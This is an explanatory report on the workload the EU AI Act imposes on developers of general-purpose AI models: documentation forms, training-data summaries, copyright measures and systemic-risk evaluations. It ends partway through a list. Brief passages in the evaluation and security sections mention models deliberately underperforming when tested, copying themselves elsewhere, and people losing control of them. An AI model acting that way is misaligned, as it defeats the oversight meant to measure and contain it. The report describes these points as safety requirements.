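# The compliance burden of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

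## What the AI Act asks of model developers, and what counts as a burden

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union regulation on developing, selling and using artificial intelligence in the EU. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. One chapter covers the companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, for the most advanced models, assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. Developers, officials and campaigners disagree about how much work this takes, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they count different things as a "burden".

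### Why models have rules of their own

Most of the Act deals with uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts demanding "high-risk" rules on other uses, such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams. Most systems pose little or no risk. This scheme works when a product has a specific purpose that officials can look up in a list, but a general-purpose AI model has no single purpose. *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, summarizes the definition of such a model: it shows significant generality, can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The same model may write birthday poems in one product and rank job applicants in another.

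A small firm might build a CV-sorting tool on a model it rents from a large developer. The firm is responsible for a high-risk product, but only the developer knows what data went into the model and where it tends to fail. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) gives this as a reason for making developers document their models, since firms need to understand a model both to build on it and to meet their own duties under the Act. A separate reason, which applies only to the most capable models, is that some dangers come from the model itself, whatever product uses it. The European Commission uses the term "systemic risks" for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause.

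The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based in any country. According to the European Commission, a model can be placed on the market through downloads, cloud services, apps, or APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to the model. A developer that only builds its model into its own chatbot has still placed it on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models that a company uses purely for inessential internal work that does not affect anyone's rights, but the exception does not cover the most advanced models.

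The European Commission explained how general a model must be in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. As SCL reported in *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the working test is that a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, images or video. FLOP are the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs during training. The guidelines give the Commission's reading of the law. As CADE noted in *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they are not legally binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

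### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 sets the duties of every provider. In the European Commission's online text of *Article 53*, which includes all amendments up to 27 July 2026, there are four main ones. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, ready for the authorities if they ask
- give information to the companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
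- publish a summary of the content that it used for training

A provider must also cooperate with the authorities, and one based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the first two duties but still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

Article 55 adds a second tier of duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists these duties in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024): evaluating the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave; assessing and mitigating systemic risks; tracking and reporting serious incidents; and protecting the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Article 53 duties still apply to these models, without the open-source exemption.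 Frontier developers, the handful of companies with the most capable models, must therefore meet both sets of duties.

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text, a model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. Because capability is hard to measure and easy to dispute, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines' test for a general-purpose model. A single chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach that total, which is why developers run many thousands of chips side by side. Developers can count operations before anyone has tested the finished model, but the count is only a rough proxy for capability, since an inefficient training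 run can use a great deal of computation and produce a mediocre model. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, and in the text of July 2026 it was still 10^25.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, requires a provider to report its own model within two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Since developers plan their computing budgets ahead, the second date can come well before training ends. Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A company might argue this if its expensive training run produced a model far behind the leaders. The provider must prove this, and the Commission must reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated".

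The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic-risk model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, even if the model is below the threshold. A provider can ask for a designation to be reassessed, but only after six months and only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of all systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

### The Code of Practice and what a signature does

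Articles 53 and 55 are short, and much of their wording is open to interpretation, such as the requirement for a "sufficiently detailed" summary. To make the duties concrete, the AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write a Code of Practice. The Office is the Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, campaign groups, rightsholders and national governments took part. The Code was published on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern every provider, while its Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to systemic-risk models. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show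 compliance, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Signing is voluntary, and a provider that signs can withdraw at any time. It can also leave out a chapter, but must then prove compliance with the matching duties in some other way.

A provider that signs the Code and follows every measure has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but the Commission can still find that it broke the law. Under Article 53, and Article 55 for systemic-risk models, providers "may rely on" codes of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists. The Code's first objective states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Act grants a stronger "presumption of conformity" to providers that follow a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's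 request. An authority that doubts such a provider must start by assuming that it complies, so far as the standard covers the duty in question. Summaries of the Code often overstate the legal value of signing. *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication*, a law firm's article on the legal site Mondaq, says that signatories receive a "presumption of compliance".

Signing the Code mainly changes how the AI Office supervises a company. The European Commission says enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must report what it does instead and explain why that is enough, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares its own measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about it. So although the Code is voluntary, it also serves as a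 benchmark for companies that don't sign it.

The Commission also says that the Code creates no new obligations and reduces the administrative burden. It gives no figure for the reduction, and it is comparing signing the Code with proving compliance some other way, which is separate from how burdensome the Act itself is. Article 56 originally let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have given the Code more force, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that option when it amended the Act in July 2026.

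### Dates and fines

The duties for providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers must comply from the start for any model they place on the EU market on or after that date. They have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

The duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them. Until 2 August 2026, it could not formally demand information, order access to a model or have one recalled, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The Commission also promised that, for that first year, it would treat the code's signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not carried out every commitment immediately after signing. The law still applied, so a provider that released a model in October 2025, for example, owed the full set of duties but did not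 yet face fines.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, and that refusing to answer a request for information is enough for a fine. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to providers with turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with EUR 10 billion in turnover could be fined up to EUR 300 million. For a start-up with a turnover of EUR 20 million, the EUR 15 million maximum would equal three quarters of a year's revenue. These maximums give little indication of what a typical fine would be.

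### Four parts of burden, and two ways of counting

The burden of complying with rules like these has four parts, and they do not share a unit.

The most obvious burden is staff time, the hours that engineers, lawyers and safety researchers spend on documentation, testing and correspondence with the AI Office. It is usually measured in person-months, each equal to one person working full time for one month. Money paid to outsiders is a separate burden, and may go to law firms, consultants or an independent laboratory that tests the model. Release is delayed when a finished model has to wait for a test or a report. A delay may cost almost nothing in wages but still matter a great deal to a company racing its competitors. Legal risk is the chance of a fine or restriction because the provider made a mistake or the Commission read a vague phrase more strictly than the provider did. In principle,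 one can price this risk by multiplying the size of a penalty by its probability. But as of early December 2026, the enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little history from which to estimate that probability.

A company can also reduce one part of the burden by increasing another. A nervous company will spend extra staff time writing longer documents than the law requires, to lower its legal risk. A company that hires outside testers spends money to save staff time. Two providers with identical duties can therefore report very different numbers of person-months without either exaggerating.

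The total burden of a duty is all the work that goes into meeting it, while the incremental burden is only the work that a provider would not have done without the Act. Some costs are one-off, while per-model costs recur with every new model.

A bakery makes the arithmetic easier to see. Suppose a new law requires a written allergen list for every cake. Designing the form and training the staff takes 10 hours, once. Each new cake then takes one hour of checking ingredients and filling in the form, but this baker always checked ingredients, which accounts for 40 minutes of the hour. With 30 new cakes a year, the hours come out like this:

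| | Total burden | Incremental burden |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| Each later year | 30 hours | 10 hours |

All four numbers are correct answers to "how much work is the allergen law?", and the largest is four times the smallest. If the baker also sends some cakes to a laboratory to test for traces of nuts, the laboratory's bill is money paid to outsiders, the days when the cake can't be sold are delay, and the chance of a fine for a wrong label is legal risk.

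The gap between total and incremental burden could be wider for AI models than for the bakery, because safety testing is expensive and a developer might do much of it anyway. A company that counts its entire testing team and an official who counts only the extra paperwork may both be reporting accurately. Total burden is the relevant figure for a new company working out how many people it needs to enter the market lawfully, while incremental burden is relevant to a legislator who wants to know how much work would disappear if the EU repealed the rules. Incremental burden is much harder to establish because it depends on a guess about what developers would have done without the Act.

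## What every provider must document and publish

Most of the work under Article 53 is documentation, so the official forms give a first measure of it. They show how many facts a provider has to collect, how much it has to write about them and how often it has to start again. The work falls on many companies besides the frontier developers. Shortly before the rules began to apply, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might have exceeded that amount, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Some of those models may never reach the EU market.

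### The Model Documentation Form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, written by a group of experts led by Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, combines the records for the authorities and for companies building on the model in a single Model Documentation Form. A signatory may use another format, as long as it records the same information.

The form has 36 named entries in eight groups. The table shows how many of them each kind of reader can receive in full or in part.

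| Group | Entries | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Architecture and other properties | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Distribution and licence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Use | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Training process | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Data | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Compute | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Energy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 33 | 33 | 20 |

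Companies building on the model should get their 20 entries without having to ask. The provider keeps the entries for the authorities on file until the AI Office requests them, for itself or for a national authority. The *Model Documentation Form* requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose and to cover only what the authority strictly needs. The AI Office can also see finer detail than anyone else. For example, it gets the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) to two significant figures, while other readers get a range such as 100 to 500 billion.

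A provider can copy most of the first four groups, which contain 19 entries, from records it already has. The first group covers names, release dates, any earlier model that this one modifies, and evidence that a copy of the model is authentic. The second covers the architecture, the main design choices, the number of parameters, and the kinds and maximum sizes of input and output. The third, on distribution and licences, covers where customers can get the model and on what terms. The fourth, on use, contains a link to the provider's acceptable use policy and describes the intended uses and the kinds of product that the model suits. Three more entries, on integration, hardware and software, are only for companies building on the model, and a provider with paying customers will normally have this information in its manuals.

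The information for the other 17 entries is harder to find. For example, the provider describes the main stages of the training process in about 400 words and explains its key choices in another 200. The reasons for those choices may be known only to the engineers who made them.

The data group is the longest. A provider ticks boxes for the types of data and where they came from, and gives the amount. It then describes how it obtained, selected and cleaned the data, how it looked for illegal material and how it dealt with bias. For data from third parties, it must explain how it got the rights, unless its public summary already does so. Filling this in is easy if the developer logged each dataset when it arrived, but if several teams collected data over several years and kept poor notes, someone has to reconstruct the history. The form does not require new checks for illegal material or bias,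 and the provider only has to describe those it carried out, "if any".

Developers track compute because they pay for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a provider estimate the total from chip usage or the model's architecture, within a 30% margin of error. A reported figure of 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP is acceptable if the true figure is between 1.4 and 2.6 × 10^24. For systemic-risk models, the total must also include the compute used to generate private synthetic data (training material that another AI model produced). A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

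The energy items are the most likely to require new measurements. The provider reports the electricity used for training in megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, and explains how it measured or estimated the number. A provider that rents its chips may not have this figure. If so, it can enter "N/A" and say what information it lacks. The provider also reports how much computation the finished model needs for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes), and describes the hardware it used. It will probably have to run or calculate a small benchmark to do this.

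Fifteen of the entries have recommended lengths, totaling about 3,000 words, two thirds of them on training and data. An engineer who had all the facts could draft this in days. If a company spends months on the form, the time must be going into finding the facts, checking them and getting lawyers to approve the wording.

### Updates, requests and records

The documentation must be complete when the provider places the model on the EU market. By then, a signatory must also have published contact details that the AI Office and companies can use to request information. If a company asks for information beyond what the form contains to understand the model's limits or meet its own duties under the Act, the provider has 14 days to answer, unless circumstances are exceptional. The provider may still protect its trade secrets. The AI Office sets a deadline for each of its own requests.

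A signatory must update the documentation when relevant facts change and keep every earlier version until ten years after the model went on the market. It must also check the quality of the records and protect them from accidental changes.

Developers often release improved versions of their models, so the amount of repeated paperwork depends on what counts as a new model. The European Commission defines a model broadly. It counts the large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities, and everything the same provider does to the model afterwards as part of one model. A company that trains one base model and releases five refinements therefore updates one set of documents five times. A new pre-training run requires a new set. Providers of systemic-risk models must also write other documents, chiefly the Model Report.

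### The public summary of training content

Unlike the form, the summary of training content is public. Its template is also compulsory, even for providers that haven't signed the Code. In the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the stated purpose is to help people exercise their rights, above all copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work. The template covers all stages of training and asks for different amounts of detail about different sources:

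| Source of data | What the provider must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest | Names of the small ones |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for what kinds of content | The rightsholders and the terms |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
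| Its own web crawling | Crawler names, purpose, behaviour and dates, types of site, and a list of the top domains | Other domains, individual pages and works |
| Data from users | Whether it used such data, and from which of its services | The data itself |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market, and a description of any others | The prompts and outputs |

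A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind used to train the model. If a model was trained on a trillion tokens of public text, for example, any public text dataset of more than 30 billion tokens is large. The provider can keep the exact mix of sources secret and need only report the total for each type of content, in broad ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

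A provider must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. If it scraped two million domains, the list has 200,000 names. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. A provider can publish the list as a downloadable file, and a short program could produce it from good crawling logs. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that a provider tell rightsholders who ask whether it scraped a domain that isn't on the list.

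A provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, both on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it later trains the model on new data that changes the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. For models on the market before August 2025, the provider may leave gaps where information is missing or would take disproportionate effort to find, as long as it explains the gaps.

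In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public summaries of training content for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft that the company had not labelled as the summary the Act requires. They found nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The template for the summary is only six pages long, but the researchers needed 242 checks to grade a completed copy. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, scored best, with 93% for transparency. Microsoft's document scored 33%. It was sparse, and it answered a question about data by saying that the company follows the law.

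So small organisations can fill in the template well, but their examples are a poor guide to a frontier developer's workload. Most came from open projects, which have less to hide, and another came from Bria AI, which had little to disclose because it trains only on licensed data. A company with a vast private crawl has to compile more information and will probably argue internally about every line that might help a competitor or a plaintiff.

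### The Copyright chapter

The remaining duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis, unless the rightsholder has opted out. A developer that trains on web pages therefore needs a way to detect opt-outs. The Code's Copyright chapter, which neither Meta nor xAI has signed, contains five measures.

Under the first measure, a signatory writes its policy in a single document, keeps it up to date and makes specific staff responsible for it. It doesn't have to publish the policy, but the chapter encourages it to publish a summary.

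The second is about lawful crawling. A signatory's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, must not get around paywalls or similar barriers. They must also skip websites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently and on a commercial scale. According to the chapter, an EU web page will link to the official lists of these sites, so developers don't have to judge the sites themselves.

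The third measure, on opt-outs, is the most open-ended. A signatory's crawlers must obey robots.txt, an old and simple protocol for listing the pages on a website that crawlers should leave alone. The signatory must also respect other machine-readable signals, such as a label inside an image file, once a standards body has adopted them or once they are technically workable and widely used by rightsholders. The company therefore has to keep track of these signals and write software to read them. It must also publish information about its crawlers and let rightsholders sign up for automatic notice of changes.

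The fourth measure requires signatories to build proportionate safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces protected training material, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. For an open-source model, a warning in the documentation replaces the ban. The fifth measure requires signatories to give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain. Signatories must act on complaints within a reasonable time, but they can ignore those that are plainly unfounded or that repeat an earlier complaint from the same person.

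The third draft of the Code, from spring 2025, also required signatories to make reasonable efforts to find out whether third parties had obeyed robots.txt when they crawled protected content, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft of EU AI Act-Related General-Purpose AI* (2025). The final chapter drops this requirement and notes only that copyright law still applies to such data, which spares developers that buy or download many datasets a good deal of checking. Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* criticises the Code's focus on crawling, since developers can obtain works in other ways, such as downloading collections of pirated books over file-sharing networks.

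The chapter states that a signatory can carry out all five measures and still break copyright law. EU copyright rules come mostly from directives, which each member state writes into its own law, so a signatory must check that its policy complies with a country's version before copying works there. The chapter provides no form for this review, and the amount of review needed depends on where the signatory collects and processes its data.

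### The open-source exemption

A provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption doesn't have to complete any of the 36-entry form or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the training summary are still compulsory because releasing a model reveals little about its training data.

The European Commission reads "free and open-source" strictly. Anyone must be able to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. A provider may forbid particular uses that would seriously endanger public safety, if the restriction is proportionate.

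To use the open-source exemption, a provider also can't charge for the model. A model doesn't qualify if it is free for academic use but paid for commercial use, or if it is available only on the provider's own website with advertising. The provider can still sell optional support. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

The Commission says that a company that trains someone else's model further on its own data becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Many companies modify models this way, and if all of them counted as providers, the Article 53 duties would reach thousands of ordinary businesses.

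Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a second company trains it further on medical texts with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The second company does not become a provider, because it has used only a twentieth of the threshold, which is a third of the original compute, or 10^24 FLOP.

If the second company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The same medical training exceeds that limit, so the company becomes a provider. A developer that keeps its compute secret can thus create paperwork for its customers. The Model Documentation Form doesn't help, because its compute entries go only to the authorities. For systemic-risk models, the replacement threshold is a hundred times higher, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but a company that exceeds it also takes on the duties for systemic-risk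 models.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it added. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, call these duties "manageable" and say that companies mostly need the same records for other reasons. They know the work at first hand as compliance professionals who run or advise businesses that use AI, but they were writing about modifiers, who do only a small share of it. They also criticise the compute test because a modification that uses little compute can change a model's risks considerably.

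In one case, an IT company sells chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It changes the instructions and connects the chatbots to its customers' documents, but does not modify the model itself. The company was unsure whether it had become a provider. It concluded that it had not, but decided to keep technical documentation anyway, so the Article 53 duties led it to do work they did not require of it.

### What happens once and what recurs

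Most of the copyright work is initial setup. A provider can write one policy for all its models, program its crawlers to read opt-outs, create a contact address for complaints and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. It then has to maintain these arrangements and handle any complaints.

A developer must complete the form and the summary for each new model. Suppose it starts two large pre-training runs a year and releases four versions of each model. It must prepare two full sets of documentation and update them for the later versions. One summary can cover several versions if its contents would be the same for each. If the training data differ, the later summaries need only cover the additional data and link to the first summary.

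Neither the Transparency chapter nor the notice that accompanies the summary template estimates how many hours this work takes. The second set of documents should take less time than the first, because providers can reuse descriptions of methods that have not changed. They must still produce new figures for data, compute and energy each time.

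## What developers of the most advanced models must do before and after release

In addition to producing the documents required of every provider, providers of systemic-risk models must identify the large-scale harm their models could cause and keep that risk within limits. Article 55 gives little detail on how to do this. For example, the July 2026 text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* requires providers to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not specify who should run the tests or how long they should take.

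Most of that detail comes from the third chapter of the Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, in which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments and four appendices of technical standards. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's web page *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They also warn that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and they urge the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier to contest. If they are right and the threshold doesn't change, companies with far fewer staff will have to do work designed for the largest developers.

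The amount of work also changes over time, because many of the commitments require "state of the art" methods, which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of the field, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. A test that was good enough in 2025 may not be in 2027. But the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and a provider can use a cheaper method if it can show the result is at least as safe.

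### The Safety and Security Framework

The first document is the Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risks in all its models. A company writes it once and then keeps it up to date. It must cover:

- the points during a model's life at which the company will run quick tests, and why it chose them
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including "risk tiers", which are levels of dangerous capability
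- the safeguards that each tier would require
- forecasts of when the company will have a model in a higher tier than any it has now
- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence decisions to go ahead
- who in the company is responsible for what
- how the company will update the Framework

The forecasts may be ranges or probabilities, but the company must explain its assumptions.

A company can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that anyone may copy, written by a research group that evaluates AI models. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code, and the template leaves gaps for reasoning that only the company can supply, such as why it tests at the points it chose. The template's fictional developer runs quick tests whenever "effective compute" (computation adjusted for better algorithms) doubles, after each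 phase of post-training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it.

If the number of chips and the algorithms stay the same, the total training compute at the end of week 1 doubles by the end of week 2, and doubles again by the ends of weeks 4, 8 and 16. A 16-week training run would therefore include four tests, one at each doubling. Developers can automate these tests, which don't have to meet the standards for full evaluations.

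The hardest part of the Framework is probably the acceptance criteria, because they limit what the company can release later. Some companies want "marginal-risk" clauses, which would give them room to respond if a competitor releases something dangerous first. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), signatories and the AI Office discussed these clauses in July 2026. The AI Office held that a company should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

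### Identifying and analysing risks

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment at least once before it places a model on the market. It starts with a list of risks. Four are compulsory for every systemic-risk model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
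- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power grids.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must then look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples range from major accidents to concentration of power and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products that use the model. Discriminatory output from a chatbot, for instance, might fail the first condition because weaker models produce it too. Of these risks, the company must write scenarios, run evaluations and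 set acceptance criteria only for those that meet all three conditions, so the conditions have a large effect on its workload.

For each risk, a signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It gathers information from sources such as scientific literature, incident databases or interviews with experts. It evaluates the model and works out the steps that could lead to a scenario. Finally, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a label such as "moderate", so the signatory doesn't need precise numbers where the science can't support them.

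CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that these steps depend on one another. For example, risk modelling should influence the choice of evaluations. A company that treats the steps as unrelated paperwork for different departments will probably have to redo some of them.

### Standards for evaluations

Evaluations are likely to take more skilled labour than any other part of the assessment. They can include question sets, practical tasks, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and "uplift studies", which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. Appendix 3 of the chapter sets standards for the full evaluations.

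Test results must be accurate in the test setting, informative about the real world, and reproducible. Testers must also try hard to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. They must match the skill of people who might misuse the model and give the model the tools it would have in real products. A company that tests hacking ability with a single plain question would learn little about what a patient attacker could do with better instructions and hacking programs. Testers must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. If the case for release depends on safeguards, they must also test those safeguards by attacking them.

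The evaluation team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues give three indications that someone is qualified: a relevant PhD or equivalent research or engineering experience, having developed a recognised evaluation method, or three years of work in the field. The team also needs:

- access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its internal calculations and written reasoning
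- information such as the model's instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough compute to run long tests, run several at once and repeat them
- enough staff and engineering support, for instance to fix software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is

The chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and evaluation methods, but it gives no amounts for compute or staff. The period is not a fixed minimum, so a company can defend a shorter one for a simple, familiar test, while a new method may need longer. The 20 days cover designing, debugging and analysing an evaluation as well as running it, so some of the work can happen before the model is ready.

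Suppose a team of three spends 20 business days on each of the four compulsory risks. The total is 240 person-days, or about 12 person-months at 20 working days a month. Four teams working at once would finish in four weeks, while a single team would need sixteen. The real number could be much higher or lower, because team size depends on the model and the company's ambitions.

A signatory must also have independent external evaluators test the model. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. They can't depend on the company financially or be under its control. The company must give them adequate access, information, time and resources, and may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without their permission.

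A signatory doesn't need external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed an assessment or was on the market before the Code. The second is when the company searched early but could not find anyone qualified. A public call for applications open for 20 business days is one example of a sufficient search. A company that goes ahead this way must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, so it will need a stronger safety case from its own tests.

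### Deciding whether to release

The company compares the results with the criteria in its Framework. Risk tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company adds a safety margin because tests can miss capabilities and safeguards can fail. It may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

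CSET notes that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but must do so in advance. This makes it harder to relax the standard when a model is ready for release and a competitor has just released one. Because providers set their own levels, two signatories with equally capable models could reach different decisions, and a cautious Framework creates more work than a permissive one.

If a risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The safeguards may include removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and initially giving access only to vetted users. The company can choose which safeguards to use, but they must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

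### Protecting the model from theft

Safeguards on a chatbot do little if someone steals the underlying model and removes them. A signatory must therefore set a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its security should withstand. The list must include the company's own staff and capable criminal groups. Samwald and colleagues describe the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who start with no access to the company and spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation.

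Appendix 4 lists 25 security objectives with a measure for each. Some measures are routine in large companies, such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates. Others are specific to AI, such as keeping a register of everywhere the company stores a model's parameters, or isolating the model so that it can't copy itself elsewhere. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objective and can tighten security in stages as its models become more capable.

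Most of these security measures are investments in infrastructure that serves every model, so the first year should be the most expensive. When the Code came out, the European Commission gave them as its example of commitments that signatories might need time to carry out. A model is exempt from the measures if it is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

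### The Model Report

The Framework describes how a company manages risk in general, while the Model Report explains why one particular model is safe enough to release. It must contain:

- **The model:** its architecture, capabilities, training and expected uses, the versions on offer, and the principles and instructions it should follow.
- **The reasons for release:** a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which the argument would fail, and how the company made the decision.
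- **The evidence:** the results of the risk analysis and all relevant evaluations, how the testers ran and scored them, and what access and resources they had.
- **Samples:** at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
- **Safeguards:** every safety and security measure, how it meets the requirements, and the limits of the safety measures.
- **Plans:** how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ.
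- **Outside reports:** any available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, with the reasons for choosing the evaluators or for having none.
- **Wider changes:** anything about the model that changes the general risk landscape, such as a new training technique that makes powerful models much cheaper.

The samples are easy to supply. A company with 50 relevant evaluations needs 250 samples, which software can pick from the test logs, though the AI Office can ask for more. The argument for release takes more judgement, because someone has to turn dozens of test results, some of them ambiguous, into a case that senior managers will sign and that regulators may later compare with what happened.

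The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must then supply an interim report without delay, containing its reasons for release and any wider changes to the risk landscape.

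A signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive information from them. CSET criticised this as a limit on outside scrutiny. It reduces companies' work on the public version but does little to reduce the work behind the confidential one.

### Work that continues after release

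A company that has released a model must keep its Model Report current. If the model is among its most capable on the market, it must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The update has to rest on a full risk assessment, though the company can reuse parts that are still appropriate. It can skip the update in three cases:

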